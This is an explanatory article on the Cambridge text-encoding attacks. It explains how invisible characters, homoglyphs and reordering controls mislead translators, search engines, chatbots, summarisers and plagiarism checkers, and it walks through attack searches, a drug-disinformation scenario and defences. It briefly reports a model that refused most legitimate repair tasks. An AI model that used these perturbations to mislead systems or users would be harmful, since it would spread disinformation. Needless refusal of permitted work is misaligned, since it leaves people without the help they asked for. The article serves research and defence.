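# The Cambridge text-encoding attacks on search engines and on models that read text as images

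## How text that looks the same can be stored differently

A text-encoding attack changes the numbers that a computer stores for a piece of text but leaves the text looking the same, or nearly the same, on the screen. Most software works from the stored numbers rather than the shapes that people read, so the attack can change its output. Nicholas Boucher and several co-authors began publishing on these attacks in 2021, when he was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. The first attacks mainly targeted language software, such as translators and filters for abusive comments.

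Two later papers extend the work. In *Boosting Big Brother* (2023), Boucher, Pajola and colleagues claim that an attacker can use altered text to control which pages a search engine returns for a particular query. They report success against Google, Bing and the open-source engine Elasticsearch, and also against two search chatbots, three text summarisers and a plagiarism checker. *When Vision Fails*, which Boucher and a different group of co-authors first posted in 2023, covers software that reads text as an image and so should be immune to changes that nobody can see. It reports that small visible changes, such as accents and similar marks on the letters, sharply lowered the software's accuracy, while nearly all the people surveyed could still read the sentences.

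### From bytes to glyphs

Unicode, the common standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point. People usually write code points in base 16 with "U+" in front, so the Latin capital H is U+0048. An encoding determines which bytes represent each code point in a file. UTF-8, by far the most common encoding on the web, uses one to four bytes per code point.

A program that displays text has to get from the bytes back to shapes. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, his doctoral thesis, describes the path:

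1. The program reads the bytes as code points, following the encoding.
2. It looks up the character that belongs to each code point.
3. It carries out any control characters, which are instructions (such as "display what follows from right to left") and not letters.
4. It draws a glyph, the visible shape, for each remaining character in the chosen font.

Nobody can reverse these steps with certainty, because many stored sequences produce the same picture. For example, most fonts draw the Cyrillic letter Н, which sounds like an English n, exactly like the Latin H. The Cyrillic letter's code point is U+041D, and UTF-8 stores it as two bytes, while the Latin letter needs one. Unicode has a good reason to keep them separate, since the lowercase Latin letter is h and the lowercase Cyrillic letter is н. As a result, a program that compares two words differing only in this letter treats them as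 different, even though they look the same.

Invisible characters add many more ways to store the same visible text. They also have legitimate uses. In Persian, for example, the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) stops two neighbouring letters from joining up. The word "hello" has four gaps between its letters. If each gap can be empty or hold one of three invisible characters, the word has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 stored forms, and a gap can hold more than one character. In his thesis, Boucher prints the digits "123" followed by 97 non-joiners, so a string with three visible characters has a stored length of 100. *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, calls this mismatch the "encoding-visualization gap".

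### Four classes of change

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) sorts the ways of exploiting this gap into four classes. A perturbation is a single small change of any class, made to stored text to mislead software. The table applies each class to one harmless word.

| Class | What the computer stores | What the reader should see |
|---|---|---|
| No change | h, e, l, l, o | hello |
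| Invisible character | h, e, zero-width space, l, l, o | hello |
| Homoglyph | h, Cyrillic е (U+0435), l, l, o | hello |
| Reordering | right-to-left override, o, l, l, e, h, end of override | hello |
| Deletion | h, e, l, X, backspace, l, o | hello |

An invisible character is one that draws nothing, such as the zero-width space (ZWSP), the zero-width joiner (ZWJ) or the non-joiner. A character missing from a font does not count, because most programs draw a box or a question mark in its place. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, listed 24 usable zero-width characters. They also note that in 2018 a security company found phishing emails that used such characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft Office 365's filters.

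Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but have different code points. How closely they match depends on the font, and the Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that readers are likely to confuse. Homoglyphs can come from the same alphabet. In the oldest case Boucher found, from July 2000, fraudsters collected passwords at an address that spelled "paypal" with a capital I in place of the final l.

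Reorderings exploit the control characters that Unicode provides for mixing English with right-to-left languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. The attacker stores the text in one order and adds controls that display it in another. This works in any font. By nesting the controls, Boucher could generate 2ⁿ⁻¹ stored orders that all look the same for a text of n characters, or 16 for "hello".

Deletions use teleprinter-era control characters, such as backspace, to make the display remove a neighbouring character that stays in the stored text. They are the least practical of the four classes. While preparing *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher and colleagues found that deletions left visible traces in most web browsers, and expected real attackers to avoid them. Most systems also omit deleted text when a user copies and pastes, so the attacker generally has to send the bytes directly to the target.

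### Why software fails on a form it has never met

*Bad Characters* tested the four classes on translation, the detection of abusive comments and three other language tasks, using models from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The perturbation budget, the largest number of changes the attacker may make to one text, ranged from zero to five. Boucher and colleagues found that one change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and that three could leave most of them "functionally broken", their description of the falling scores, for which they set no fixed threshold. Invisible characters, however, had no effect on IBM's detector of abusive comments or on the models for recognising names and emotions. Boucher suspects that those models either discarded the characters or had met them in training.

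The failures come from the way language models take in text. A tokeniser first cuts the text into words or parts of words, and the system looks up each piece in a fixed dictionary. Each entry is a list of numbers, learned in training, that the model calculates with in place of the text. Early systems replaced any piece missing from the dictionary with a single placeholder for unknown input. Many later ones split an unfamiliar word into smaller familiar pieces. This helps with a rare surname but not with a character missing from the dictionary, and all five open-source models in the tests failed despite using such methods.

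Each class affects the model differently. A zero-width space inside "hello" can leave the model with two fragments and a placeholder between them. A homoglyph produces a word that the dictionary either lacks or contains with a poor entry, because the training text rarely used that spelling. After a reordering the model processes "olleh", and after a deletion it still processes the X that the reader never sees. When Boucher tested Google Translate from English to Russian, it correctly turned "paypal" into "PayPal", but with a Cyrillic а in the word it returned "папа", the Russian for "dad". A search index can fail more simply, because a query in one stored form may not match a page that uses another.

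Boucher thinks adding the missing characters to the dictionary would not be enough. The model would still have seen few examples of them in training, and reordered text would still arrive in the wrong order. One remaining defence is to sanitise the text by removing or replacing unusual code points before the software processes it. The other is to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), a defence that *When Vision Fails* tries to defeat.

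Most of the models in these tests are now old, but the problem persists. garak, a tool for testing language models, now includes all four classes among its standard probes. In *TinyAttack*, Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu examine the decorative letters common on social media and describe large language models as still brittle against subtle changes to their input.

### How an attacker finds a change that works

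The attacker has to choose where to make the changes and which characters to use. A sentence of 50 characters has 51 places for an invisible character. With three such characters to choose from, there are 153 options for a single change and more than 600 million combinations for five. Trying them all is impractical, and in a black-box attack, the attacker has only the system's outputs to guide the search.

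*Bad Characters* used differential evolution, a general method of searching by trial and error. It works as follows:

1. Create a set of candidates at random. Each candidate is a list of numbers that fixes the place and type of every change.
2. Make a rival for each candidate by combining three others. For some positions in the list, picked at random, the rival's number is a + F × (b − c), where a, b and c are the numbers that the three others have in that position and F is a fixed weight. The remaining numbers come from the candidate itself.
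3. Apply the candidate and its rival to the text, run the model on both versions, and keep whichever does better for the attacker.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then take the best candidate.

Suppose three candidates put their invisible character after the 12th, 30th and 20th letters, and F is 0.5. The rival then puts it after letter 12 + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 17. Because the size of each step depends on the differences between candidates, the search takes large steps through the text while the candidates are scattered and smaller ones as the good ones gather in the same region.

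What counts as "better" in the search depends on the attacker's aim. To spoil a translation, the search maximises the output's distance from the original translation, measured in single-character edits. To force a particular output, it minimises the distance to that output, and to slow a system down, it maximises the running time.

Boucher used 32 candidates and at most ten rounds in most of the experiments. An attack on one sentence took an average of 432 seconds against Facebook's translation model and 18 seconds against IBM's detector. The search may not find the best possible attack, so a more patient attacker could do at least as much damage as was measured.

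The attack also needs little information about the model. In one experiment the attacker tried to force a chosen answer from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With five changes, the attack succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases when the attacker could see the model's probabilities, and in up to 79.6% when only the final answer was visible. Often the attacker doesn't even need to search for changes that work. When Boucher made changes by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to succeed, particularly against models with only a few possible answers.

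The later papers use evolutionary search to different degrees. *When Vision Fails* uses it to place combining marks, code points that add an accent or similar mark to the character before them. In *Boosting Big Brother*, only the attack on summarisers uses it. This different form of the search starts from a completely altered text and removes changes at random as long as the attack still works. For the search engines, Boucher and colleagues applied fixed rules or put the changes in random places.

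### Publication history

*Bad Characters*, by Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot, appeared as a preprint in June 2021 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti, of the University of Padua, had independently reached part of the same idea and posted their own attack using zero-width characters in April 2021.

The two groups then worked together on *Boosting Big Brother*, written by Boucher, Pajola, Shumailov, Anderson and Conti. They presented it in Hong Kong in October 2023 at RAID, a research conference on computer attacks and defences, where it won the best paper award. Boucher credits Pajola with the measurements on the open internet and with proposing the definitions of the paper's measures of success.

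Papernot rejoined Boucher, Shumailov and Anderson for *When Vision Fails*, and Jenny Blessing joined the group. They posted the paper in June 2023, but it was not formally published until October 2025, at the LAMPS workshop. Boucher's thesis, submitted in December 2023, has a long chapter on *Bad Characters* and the search-engine work, but it includes the vision paper only in a list of publications, as "Under Review".

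## Tests on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch

In the attack that Boucher and colleagues propose, someone wants planted pages to appear on the first page of results when a victim searches for a particular term. The attacker can publish websites and submit them to search engines. However, the attacker can't alter the engine, doesn't know which one the victim will use, and can't push a page above similar pages that belong to other people. The example in the paper is a disinformation campaign for an unproven drug:

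1. The attacker builds several fake websites that praise the drug.
2. On all of them, the attacker alters the drug's name in the same way, for instance by swapping the same letters for homoglyphs.
3. The attacker submits the sites to the main search engines and checks that they have entered the index.
4. The attacker promotes the drug on social media, using the altered name.
5. A reader who wants to know more copies the name from the post into a search box, because it is too long to retype.
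6. The engine looks for the altered name, finds it only on the fake sites and puts them at the top.
7. The reader concludes that most of the internet agrees with the post.

Anyone who types the name gets the ordinary results, so the fake sites stay largely hidden from regulators. The attack fails against people who retype the name or go straight to a source they trust, but Boucher and colleagues accept this because a campaign needs to deceive only some of its readers.

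### Three scores

The hiding score is 1 if a search in ordinary text leaves the altered page out of the first page of results, and 0 if the page is there. The surfacing score is 1 if a search in altered text returns the altered page, and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging each score over many pages gives a percentage. The attacker needs both to be high, because the planted page should appear only for the victim.

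The disruption score compares the results of an ordinary query with those of its altered twin:

disruption = 1 − (results that appear in both lists ÷ results in the ordinary list)

If the ordinary query returns 10 results and the altered query returns 3 of them, disruption is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The score ignores the order of the results. It also treats all replacements alike, so a planted page counts the same as a harmless page on the same subject.

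### Eight versions of Simple Wikipedia

The test material came from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English that had 224,219 articles at the time. Boucher and colleagues removed the formatting and pictures and produced eight versions of each article they used. One was unaltered, for comparison. Three had an invisible character (ZWSP, ZWNJ or ZWJ) between every two characters. One replaced each character with a randomly chosen homoglyph, and another reordered the whole text. The last two used deletions, with an extra X before each backspace or delete character.

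Elasticsearch is software that organisations run on their own documents, so the group could load every version of all 224,219 articles into a local copy of Elasticsearch 8.5.3. Google and Bing don't accept text directly, so the group put eight versions of 100 random articles on a public website, the "Bad Search Wiki", and asked both companies to index it.

Getting the site indexed was hard. It needed correctly formatted site maps, crawl requests and a suitable domain name, and after a year Google had not indexed all of it. Bing indexed even fewer pages, so the group set up a second copy of the site and combined the results. Even then, a chart in Boucher's thesis shows fewer than 80 indexed pages for any version. A real attacker might find this easier because the fake drug sites would contain mostly normal text, but step 3 of the attack is clearly not automatic.

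In the hiding test, the group searched one version at a time, using each article's ordinary title. In the surfacing test, they searched the whole site using the altered title, so the right page had to compete with the other versions of the same article.

### Results on the test site

The paper's summary table gives only the changes from the unaltered version, which are easy to misread. The table below gives the actual scores from the thesis, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

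| Version | Google hiding | Google surfacing | Bing hiding | Bing surfacing | Elasticsearch hiding | Elasticsearch surfacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| ZWSP | 100% (+100) | 45% (+6) | 100% (+98) | 87% (−11) | 100% (+99) | 0% (−98) |
| ZWNJ | 1% (+1) | 45% (+6) | 100% (+98) | 93% (−5) | 100% (+99) | 99% (+1) |
| ZWJ | 2% (+2) | 34% (−5) | 100% (+98) | 73% (−25) | 100% (+99) | 99% (+1) |
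| Homoglyphs | 100% (+100) | 97% (+58) | 100% (+98) | 71% (−27) | 100% (+99) | 99% (+1) |
| Reordering | 100% (+100) | 98% (+59) | 79% (+77) | 100% (+2) | 100% (+99) | 99% (+1) |
| Backspace | 100% (+100) | 20% (−19) | 60% (+58) | 40% (−58) | 100% (+99) | 99% (+1) |
| Delete | 96% (+96) | 18% (−21) | 71% (+69) | 57% (−41) | 100% (+99) | 99% (+1) |

On Google, the attack worked with homoglyphs and reordering. Ordinary searches never returned the altered pages on the first page of results, while altered searches nearly always did. ZWSP and the two deletion versions were good at hiding pages from ordinary searches but poor at surfacing them in altered ones. ZWNJ and ZWJ hid little, and Boucher and colleagues conclude that Google already had a defence against those two characters.

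The rises of 58 and 59 points overstate how much the alteration itself helped, because the unaltered pages appeared only 39% of the time. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated the unaltered, ZWNJ and ZWJ pages as duplicates and picked one at random. Each would then appear about a third of the time, which is close to the results (39%, 45% and 34%). The scores of 97% and 98% are a better measure of the attack's effect than the rises.

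Bing's unaltered pages surfaced 98% of the time, so the altered versions had almost no room to improve, and most of the changes are negative. Even so, Bing was more widely vulnerable than Google. All three invisible characters hid every indexed page and still surfaced 73–93% of them. The samples had fewer than 80 pages, so chance alone could move a score of 73% by about ten points either way.

### Elasticsearch and the zero-width space

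Elasticsearch seemed to have no defence, except that searches containing ZWSPs never found the matching ZWSP page. Boucher and colleagues infer that Elasticsearch ignores ZWSPs in queries. The altered query would then be the same as the ordinary one, which doesn't find altered pages.

Another of their results counts against the idea that Elasticsearch simply drops ZWSPs from queries. They made a second ZWSP version with the characters only in the titles, in random numbers. Ordinary queries missed these pages as well, but altered queries found them 99% of the time. If Elasticsearch had dropped the ZWSPs, the altered queries should have missed the pages too.

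The way Elasticsearch divides text into words may explain more. Its standard tokenizer follows the Unicode Consortium's word-boundary rules, according to Elastic's documentation page *Standard tokenizer*. Under these rules, a ZWSP separates words, while a ZWNJ, ZWJ or direction control inside a word does not. With ZWSPs between its letters, "dog" becomes three words, "d", "o" and "g", which occur on practically every page of the ZWSP version. With ZWJs between its letters, it stays a single word that few pages contain. The second ZWSP version could still work if its titles broke into longer and rarer pieces.

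But the same rules also separate words at backspace and delete characters. The versions of "dog" containing those characters should break into pieces such as "dX" and "oX", which would be about as common as single letters, yet their pages surfaced 99% of the time. Word-splitting fits the two ZWSP results better than Boucher and colleagues' explanation does, but it can't account for the whole pattern if the test used the standard tokenizer. They don't name the tokenizer or the type of query. Anyone could check how Elasticsearch splits the altered titles by running them through its command for listing the words it finds in a text.

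The group also added a second homoglyph version, with characters picked by hand to look as close to the originals as possible. It also scored 99% for surfacing. This matters because randomly chosen homoglyphs can look slightly wrong, and the tests on Google and Bing used only random ones.

### Searches of the open web

A separate experiment used the full indexes of Google and Bing. The group took 100 questions at random from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, and made one, three, five, seven or nine changes to each, in random places. They then measured disruption. The scores at nine changes were:

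| Change | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| ZWSP | 68% | 87% |
| ZWNJ | 21% | 61% |
| ZWJ | 2% | 86% |
| Homoglyphs | 77% | 88% |
| Reordering | 99% | 98% |
| Delete | 66% | 90% |

Reordering disrupted search results with the fewest changes. After only three reorderings, Google returned about one in ten of the original results. The comparison isn't quite equal, because one reordering needs several control characters and also moves letters, while one ZWSP adds a single character. Most of the other changes did more damage as more of them were added. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a query may keep its meaning after one badly placed change but is likely to lose it after nine.

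The charts don't show how much results vary when the same unaltered query is sent twice. Google's results probably vary very little, since its score for ZWJ was 2%. The data don't rule out larger variation for Bing, whose lowest score at nine changes was 61%.

Other results replaced the missing ones. The group collected 26,404 that appeared only for altered queries, from 6,567 websites. Wikipedia appeared most often (1,351 times), followed by ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers (1,132), and Quora, a question-and-answer site (449). The top ten also included IMDb, YouTube and the *New York Times*, and ordinary searches return the same sort of sites.

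The five pages returned most often all came from reordered queries on Bing, and most had hyphens or spaces between the letters of their titles or text. One document on doczz.net appeared for 74 queries, and a broken PDF on a NASA site for 59. This suggests that Bing was breaking the reordered queries into fragments and matching them with pages whose text was already broken up. Such pages could compete with the pages an attacker creates.

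### From the scores to the drug campaign

The tests support the claims that a search engine can treat altered text as different text and that an altered query can bring up an altered page. Nobody tested the whole attack from start to finish, and several of its steps could work less well than the scores suggest.

The biggest limitation is that Boucher and colleagues measured surfacing only among the pages of their own site, which held at most eight versions of 100 articles. On the open web, a planted page would have to outrank everything else the engine considers relevant, including the garbled documents described above. Their open-web experiment didn't test this, because they didn't plant any pages or look for them. It showed that altered queries lose their normal results, which is necessary for the attack but far from sufficient.

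If the engine treats the altered name as a new word, only the attacker's pages contain it, so they have no competition. Whether it does depends on how much of the text is altered. The blog post on Light Blue Touchpaper describes a seller who replaces one character in the drug's name, while the surfacing tests altered whole titles, leaving the engine little to recognise. With only one strange character, an engine might treat the name as a spelling mistake and return the ordinary results. In the open-web test, small changes did less damage.

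Hiding pages from ordinary searches may also be harder in practice. The test pages on Google and Bing were altered throughout, so an ordinary search had no normal words to match. In the drug example, only the drug's name is altered, so someone who searched for the disease could still find the fake sites. This would make the sites less hidden but might suit the attacker.

Nobody measured how often people paste search terms, or how many would paste a name from a social media post. The experiments also didn't involve social media, so they don't show whether the altered name survives being posted and copied. The group sent its queries through Google's and Microsoft's search APIs, while a victim would use the ordinary search page.

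### Warnings and sanitisation

The simplest defence that Boucher and colleagues propose is to warn the user. A search engine could highlight suspicious characters in the search box or display a message when it finds them, and users could then decide whether to retype the term. A short pattern-matching rule would detect invisible characters, direction controls, deletion characters and a selected list of homoglyphs. But a warning relies on users understanding it, and some of these characters are normal in languages such as Persian and Arabic.

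The more thorough option is to sanitise text before searching. The engine would remove invisible characters, apply direction and deletion controls so that the stored text matches what is displayed, and replace homoglyphs with common letters. If an engine cleans only its queries, searches can't reach the planted pages, but they also can't reach legitimate pages that contain the same characters. If it cleans the index as well, all versions of a word match and the planted pages compete normally with other pages. Google's results for ZWNJ and ZWJ look like the second case, which suggests that sanitisation can work on a very large index.

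Homoglyphs are the difficult part. In his thesis, Boucher calls a complete list of replacements "a daunting task" because Unicode is so large, although software that compares the shapes of characters could help build one. He also suggests looking for words that mix alphabets. People often use two languages in a sentence but rarely in a word, so an engine could pick the main alphabet of each word and convert the remaining letters to it. This would catch a Cyrillic а in "paypal" but not a capital I in place of the l, since both of those letters are Latin. Discarding mixed words would not solve the problem, because an attacker could then make a word disappear by adding a single foreign letter.

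### Disclosure and later changes

Boucher and colleagues notified the operators of the two commercial search engines before publishing, but the paper reports no reply or fix. After their earlier paper, *Bad Characters*, they had contacted the organisations whose language models they had broken and suggested defences. More than two years later, Boucher found "virtually no changes" except in Google Translate, which had apparently become robust against homoglyphs and invisible characters but not against direction controls.

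This response was unusual for a text-encoding attack. When Boucher and Anderson reported a related attack on program code, GitHub, the makers of the Rust programming language and several others released fixes. Boucher offers several reasons for the difference: retraining a large model is slow and expensive, people who build models are less used to shipping urgent repairs, and security and machine-learning teams can each expect the other to act. The first reason applies less to search engines, which could add a cleaning step without retraining anything.

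No 2025 or 2026 retest of the search attack has turned up, so the scores describe the engines as they were in 2023 at the latest. Repeating the tests has also become harder because Microsoft retired the public Bing Search and Bing Custom Search APIs on 11 August 2025. Microsoft recommended a service that supplies Bing results to AI systems, but a developer quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* complained that it gives no access to the raw results, which are needed to calculate the three scores.

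Google's interface is closed to new customers and will stop working for existing ones on 1 January 2027, according to Google's developer documentation, *Custom Search JSON API*. Google suggests a different product for searches of up to 50 websites, which might be enough for the hiding and surfacing tests. For the open-web test, researchers would have to request access to a separate full-web service, according to Google's January 2026 announcement, *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. Elasticsearch is the easiest of the three to retest, because anyone can run it locally and the code for the original experiments is public.

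## Tests on search chatbots, summarisers and a plagiarism checker

In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, based on OpenAI's model GPT-4, and Google released a competitor called Bard. Both answered questions in prose and listed web pages as their sources. Boucher and colleagues tested whether altered text would also mislead them, then tried the same changes on programs that summarise news articles and on Grammarly's plagiarism checker.

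### Altered titles in Bing's chatbot and Bard

A script sent both chatbots every article title from the group's test site, the altered copy of part of Simple Wikipedia. It sent each title once in ordinary text and once with each of the seven changes, opening a new session each time so that earlier titles couldn't influence the answer.

The group compared the cited links using the disruption score, the share of the ordinary links that go missing. It compared the text using chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share. For example, "hello" contains the two-letter sequences he, el, ll and lo, while "hallo" contains ha, al, ll and lo, so half of them match. The usual version of chrF counts sequences of one to six characters and combines the counts into a single score.

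The table shows how much disruption rose for the links and how much chrF fell for the text, both relative to the unaltered titles. Higher numbers mean more changed.

| Change | Bing links | Bing text | Bard links | Bard text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWSP | 23% | 30% | 37% | 61% |
| ZWNJ | 18% | 35% | 28% | 53% |
| ZWJ | 27% | 36% | 23% | 52% |
| Homoglyphs | 93% | 85% | 100% | 88% |
| Reordering | 100% | 92% | 100% | 94% |
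| Backspace | 33% | 39% | 40% | 61% |
| Delete | 35% | 40% | 36% | 62% |

Homoglyphs and reordering replaced nearly all the links. Invisible characters had much less effect, which is surprising for Bing because nine of them in a question had removed most of the results from its ordinary search engine. The chatbot lost only 18–27% of its links with an invisible character between every two characters of the title. The inputs were different, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-4 may have disregarded the invisible characters and searched for the normal title.

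The altered titles changed the answers and the sources, but these results don't show that either chatbot cited a planted page, which an attacker with fake drug websites would need. The group didn't report where the new links led, and the disruption score also reaches 100% if the chatbot cites nothing. The text scores fell by more than 90 points, which suggests that this may have happened. Even two unrelated English passages share many short sequences, so such a large fall could mean that many replies were very short, such as an apology, or in another language.

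The chatbots also had very few clues, because every character in the titles was altered and the titles had no surrounding sentence. Someone who pastes a drug's name into a question would type the rest of the question normally.

### Variation between runs

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so some of the change in the table may have nothing to do with the altered text. Running each unaltered title a second time would show how much. Boucher and colleagues include an unaltered control in their charts but don't say whether it was a second run.

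The group probably compared each ordinary answer with itself rather than with one from a separate run, in which case the control doesn't account for ordinary variation. Reordering raised disruption by 100 points on both chatbots, which is possible only if the control scored zero. Two separate runs would have had to cite the same pages for practically every title to produce that score.

As with the search engines, the lowest scores, about 18% for Bing's links and 23% for Bard's, give a rough limit on ordinary variation. Such variation therefore can't explain the results for homoglyphs and reordering, but it could explain much of the 18–40% for the other changes.

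*Don't Measure Once* (2026) measured this variation by comparing the sources that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode listed for identical queries sent within 24 hours of each other. The average overlap, defined as the shared sources divided by all the sources in either list, was 0.32–0.43. Two lists of ten links that share five would have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33, and a disruption score of 50%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found similar overlaps for the cited websites, from about 0.30 for Gemini to 0.50 for Perplexity. Anyone repeating the 2023 test on these products would need to run each unaltered query several times to get meaningful scores.

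One reason for the variation is that the assistants write their own search queries. In *Ask Again* (2026), ChatGPT used the same query throughout only 2 of 400 sets of repeated runs, while Perplexity did so in 298. An altered name reaches the search engine only if the assistant copies it exactly into its query.

### The Mikado attack on summarisers

Someone who alters the text of a web page can't know which program will summarise it, or when. Boucher and colleagues therefore wanted changes that would spoil the output of many summarisers. They called their method Mikado, which is also the name of a game where players take sticks from a pile without moving the others. It works as follows:

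1. Alter the whole article with one technique, such as a ZWSP between every two characters.
2. Summarise the original and the altered article, remove any leftover changes from the second summary, and compare the two.
3. Make 20 copies of the altered article and remove 250 of the changes from each, at random.
4. Summarise the copies and pick the one whose summary is least like the original summary.
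5. If that summary is still different enough, keep the copy and return to step 3. Otherwise stop and use the previous version.

"Different enough" meant a BLEU score of at most 0.1. BLEU measures how many sequences of words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. Step 2 has to clean the summary because BLEU would otherwise treat words that look the same but are encoded differently as different words. The group couldn't clean reordered text reliably, so it left reordering out. An attacker who has no summariser to practise on can skip the search and publish the fully altered article.

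The test used 500 random news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The group ran the search on a Facebook summariser, then gave the finished articles to two other models. For all five techniques, BLEU scores were around 0.1 on the Facebook model and below 0.2 on the other two.

The group chose 0.1 as the limit for the search, so it is less informative than it looks. The scores on the other two models matter more, because the search never used those models. But both are smaller versions of BART, the design behind the Facebook model, so their scores are weak evidence about unrelated summarisers. Boucher and colleagues also don't report how many changes were left at the end, so it's unclear how few an attacker would need to make to an article.

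A summary can also get a low BLEU score because its wording differs, even if it isn't a bad summary. In one published example, the original summary reports that the director of a *Wonder Woman* film is leaving. The summary of the altered article scored only 0.01, yet it keeps the main news that the director and the studio had parted. It is still worse than the original, because it drops the release date and adds a confusing line about golden lassos.

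Some of the damage may have occurred because altered text breaks into many more tokens, the pieces that a model processes, and many models read only a fixed number of them. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) measured this effect for a detector of machine-written text with a limit of 512 tokens. The limit cut short 5.2% of the ordinary texts, 87.3% of those with homoglyphs and 99.4% of those with ZWSPs. If the same thing happened to the news articles, the summarisers may not have processed the later paragraphs.

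### Fifty quotations in Grammarly

Grammarly offered no way to automate its plagiarism checker, so the group entered the texts by hand through the website. They took 50 quotations from a public collection and altered them as heavily as possible with ZWSPs, ZWNJs, ZWJs, homoglyphs and reordering. They could not test deletions because the browser applied them before Grammarly received the text. The checker flagged none of the altered quotations as copied.

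Grammarly missed all 50 texts. If it could catch more than about 6% of such texts, it would probably have caught at least one, so this would normally be strong evidence despite the small sample. But Boucher and colleagues don't report whether it flagged the same quotations in ordinary text. If it ignores very short passages, it would have missed them anyway. The test also can't show how Grammarly would have treated an essay with a few altered words.

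### Language models as a repair tool

Microsoft has since replaced Bing's chatbot with Copilot, and Google has replaced Bard with Gemini, so the 2023 scores are for products that no longer exist. Newer language models can often work out what altered text is supposed to say, and some researchers now use them to repair it.

Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, tested this on tweets with homoglyphs. They collected 2,433 altered spellings from real offensive tweets and inserted them into an existing set of ordinary tweets, which gave them nearly 30,000 altered tweets with known originals. They tried two methods with two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the direct method, the model had to find and replace the homoglyphs itself. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model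 filled in the blanks.

The table gives the average cosine similarity between the repaired and the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. People had written the correct versions of the real tweets.

| Method | Tweets altered for the test (28,746) | Real altered tweets (700) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFKD, a standard Unicode conversion | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Unidecode, a fixed replacement table | 0.78 | 0.69 |
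| Llama, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Llama, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o-mini clearly did best, but Llama did worse than the replacement table on the real tweets. The standard Unicode conversion was useless here because it merges different ways of storing the same letter but doesn't convert lookalikes from other alphabets.

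The repairs also helped hate-speech detectors. Cooper and colleagues ran four of them on the 700 real tweets and scored them with F1, which falls when a detector misses hateful tweets or flags harmless ones. The detectors scored 0.24–0.52 on the unrepaired tweets and 0.56–0.69 after GPT-4o-mini's direct repairs, almost the same as on the versions corrected by people (0.57–0.71).

Both models sometimes censored swear words instead of restoring them, even though the tool was meant to expose abuse. Llama refused to repair 95% of the texts when its instructions included one set of example tweets. The homoglyphs were mostly Cyrillic, and the study didn't cover invisible characters or reordering.

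Larger models can recover altered words with very little context. In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra (2025) showed people and models single words with some letters replaced by lookalikes, many of them visibly odd. The people recovered 63.2% of the words. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 11.3 percentage points higher, while the largest Llama 2 model scored 22.9 points lower. These models all date from 2023, the year of the chatbot test, so a chatbot's ability to read altered text probably depended heavily on the model behind it.

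### Models that get no warning

A repair tool is designed for text that may be damaged, but a chatbot usually has to detect the damage without being told. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested both situations. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, so they added invisible characters after every character of school maths problems. The invisible characters came from a set of 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of a symbol.

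The results varied between models. With one invisible character after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and with three it still solved 70.6% of the problems. Qwen3-30B's accuracy, in its reasoning mode, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three. Telling it to remove the noise raised its accuracy to 72.8% with one invisible character but made almost no difference with three.

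Zhuo and colleagues also separated two effects that the Cambridge attacks combine. When they split text into single characters without adding any, most of the larger models lost only a few points. The extra characters caused most of the harm, and mixing different ones made it worse. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the same invisible character appeared throughout, but only 2.2% when the characters came from the full set of 256. The 2023 chatbot test used one type of invisible character at a time, so it may have understated what a more careful attacker could do.

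Attackers can also look for characters that a particular model doesn't recognise. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a simple way to find them, by asking the chatbot what a character is and using it if the chatbot fails to identify it. Popular chatbots recognised many homoglyphs and replaced them with the normal letters, but most failed on one version of the digit 7 that people could read easily.

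An assistant can read a question correctly and still give a bad answer if its search step has found the wrong documents. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages that match the question and passes them to the language model. The program usually turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for the closest match. *EmoRAG* (2025) shows that an emoticon can shift these numbers enough to match a question with a planted passage that contains the same emoticon. For example, a beginner who adds the emoticon to a programming question could get insecure code back.

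This is close to the attack on search engines, because the planted text appears mainly for people who use the trigger. However, an emoticon is visible, so the victim could notice it and leave it out. An invisible character could serve as the trigger only if it were still in the text when the program calculated the embedding, and a system that cleaned its text first would remove it.

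## Experiments on models that read text as an image, and a survey of human readers

One defence against text-encoding attacks is to render the text as an image, run OCR on it, and pass only the OCR output to the language model. Two encodings of "hello" that look the same then produce the same image, so the model receives the same text.

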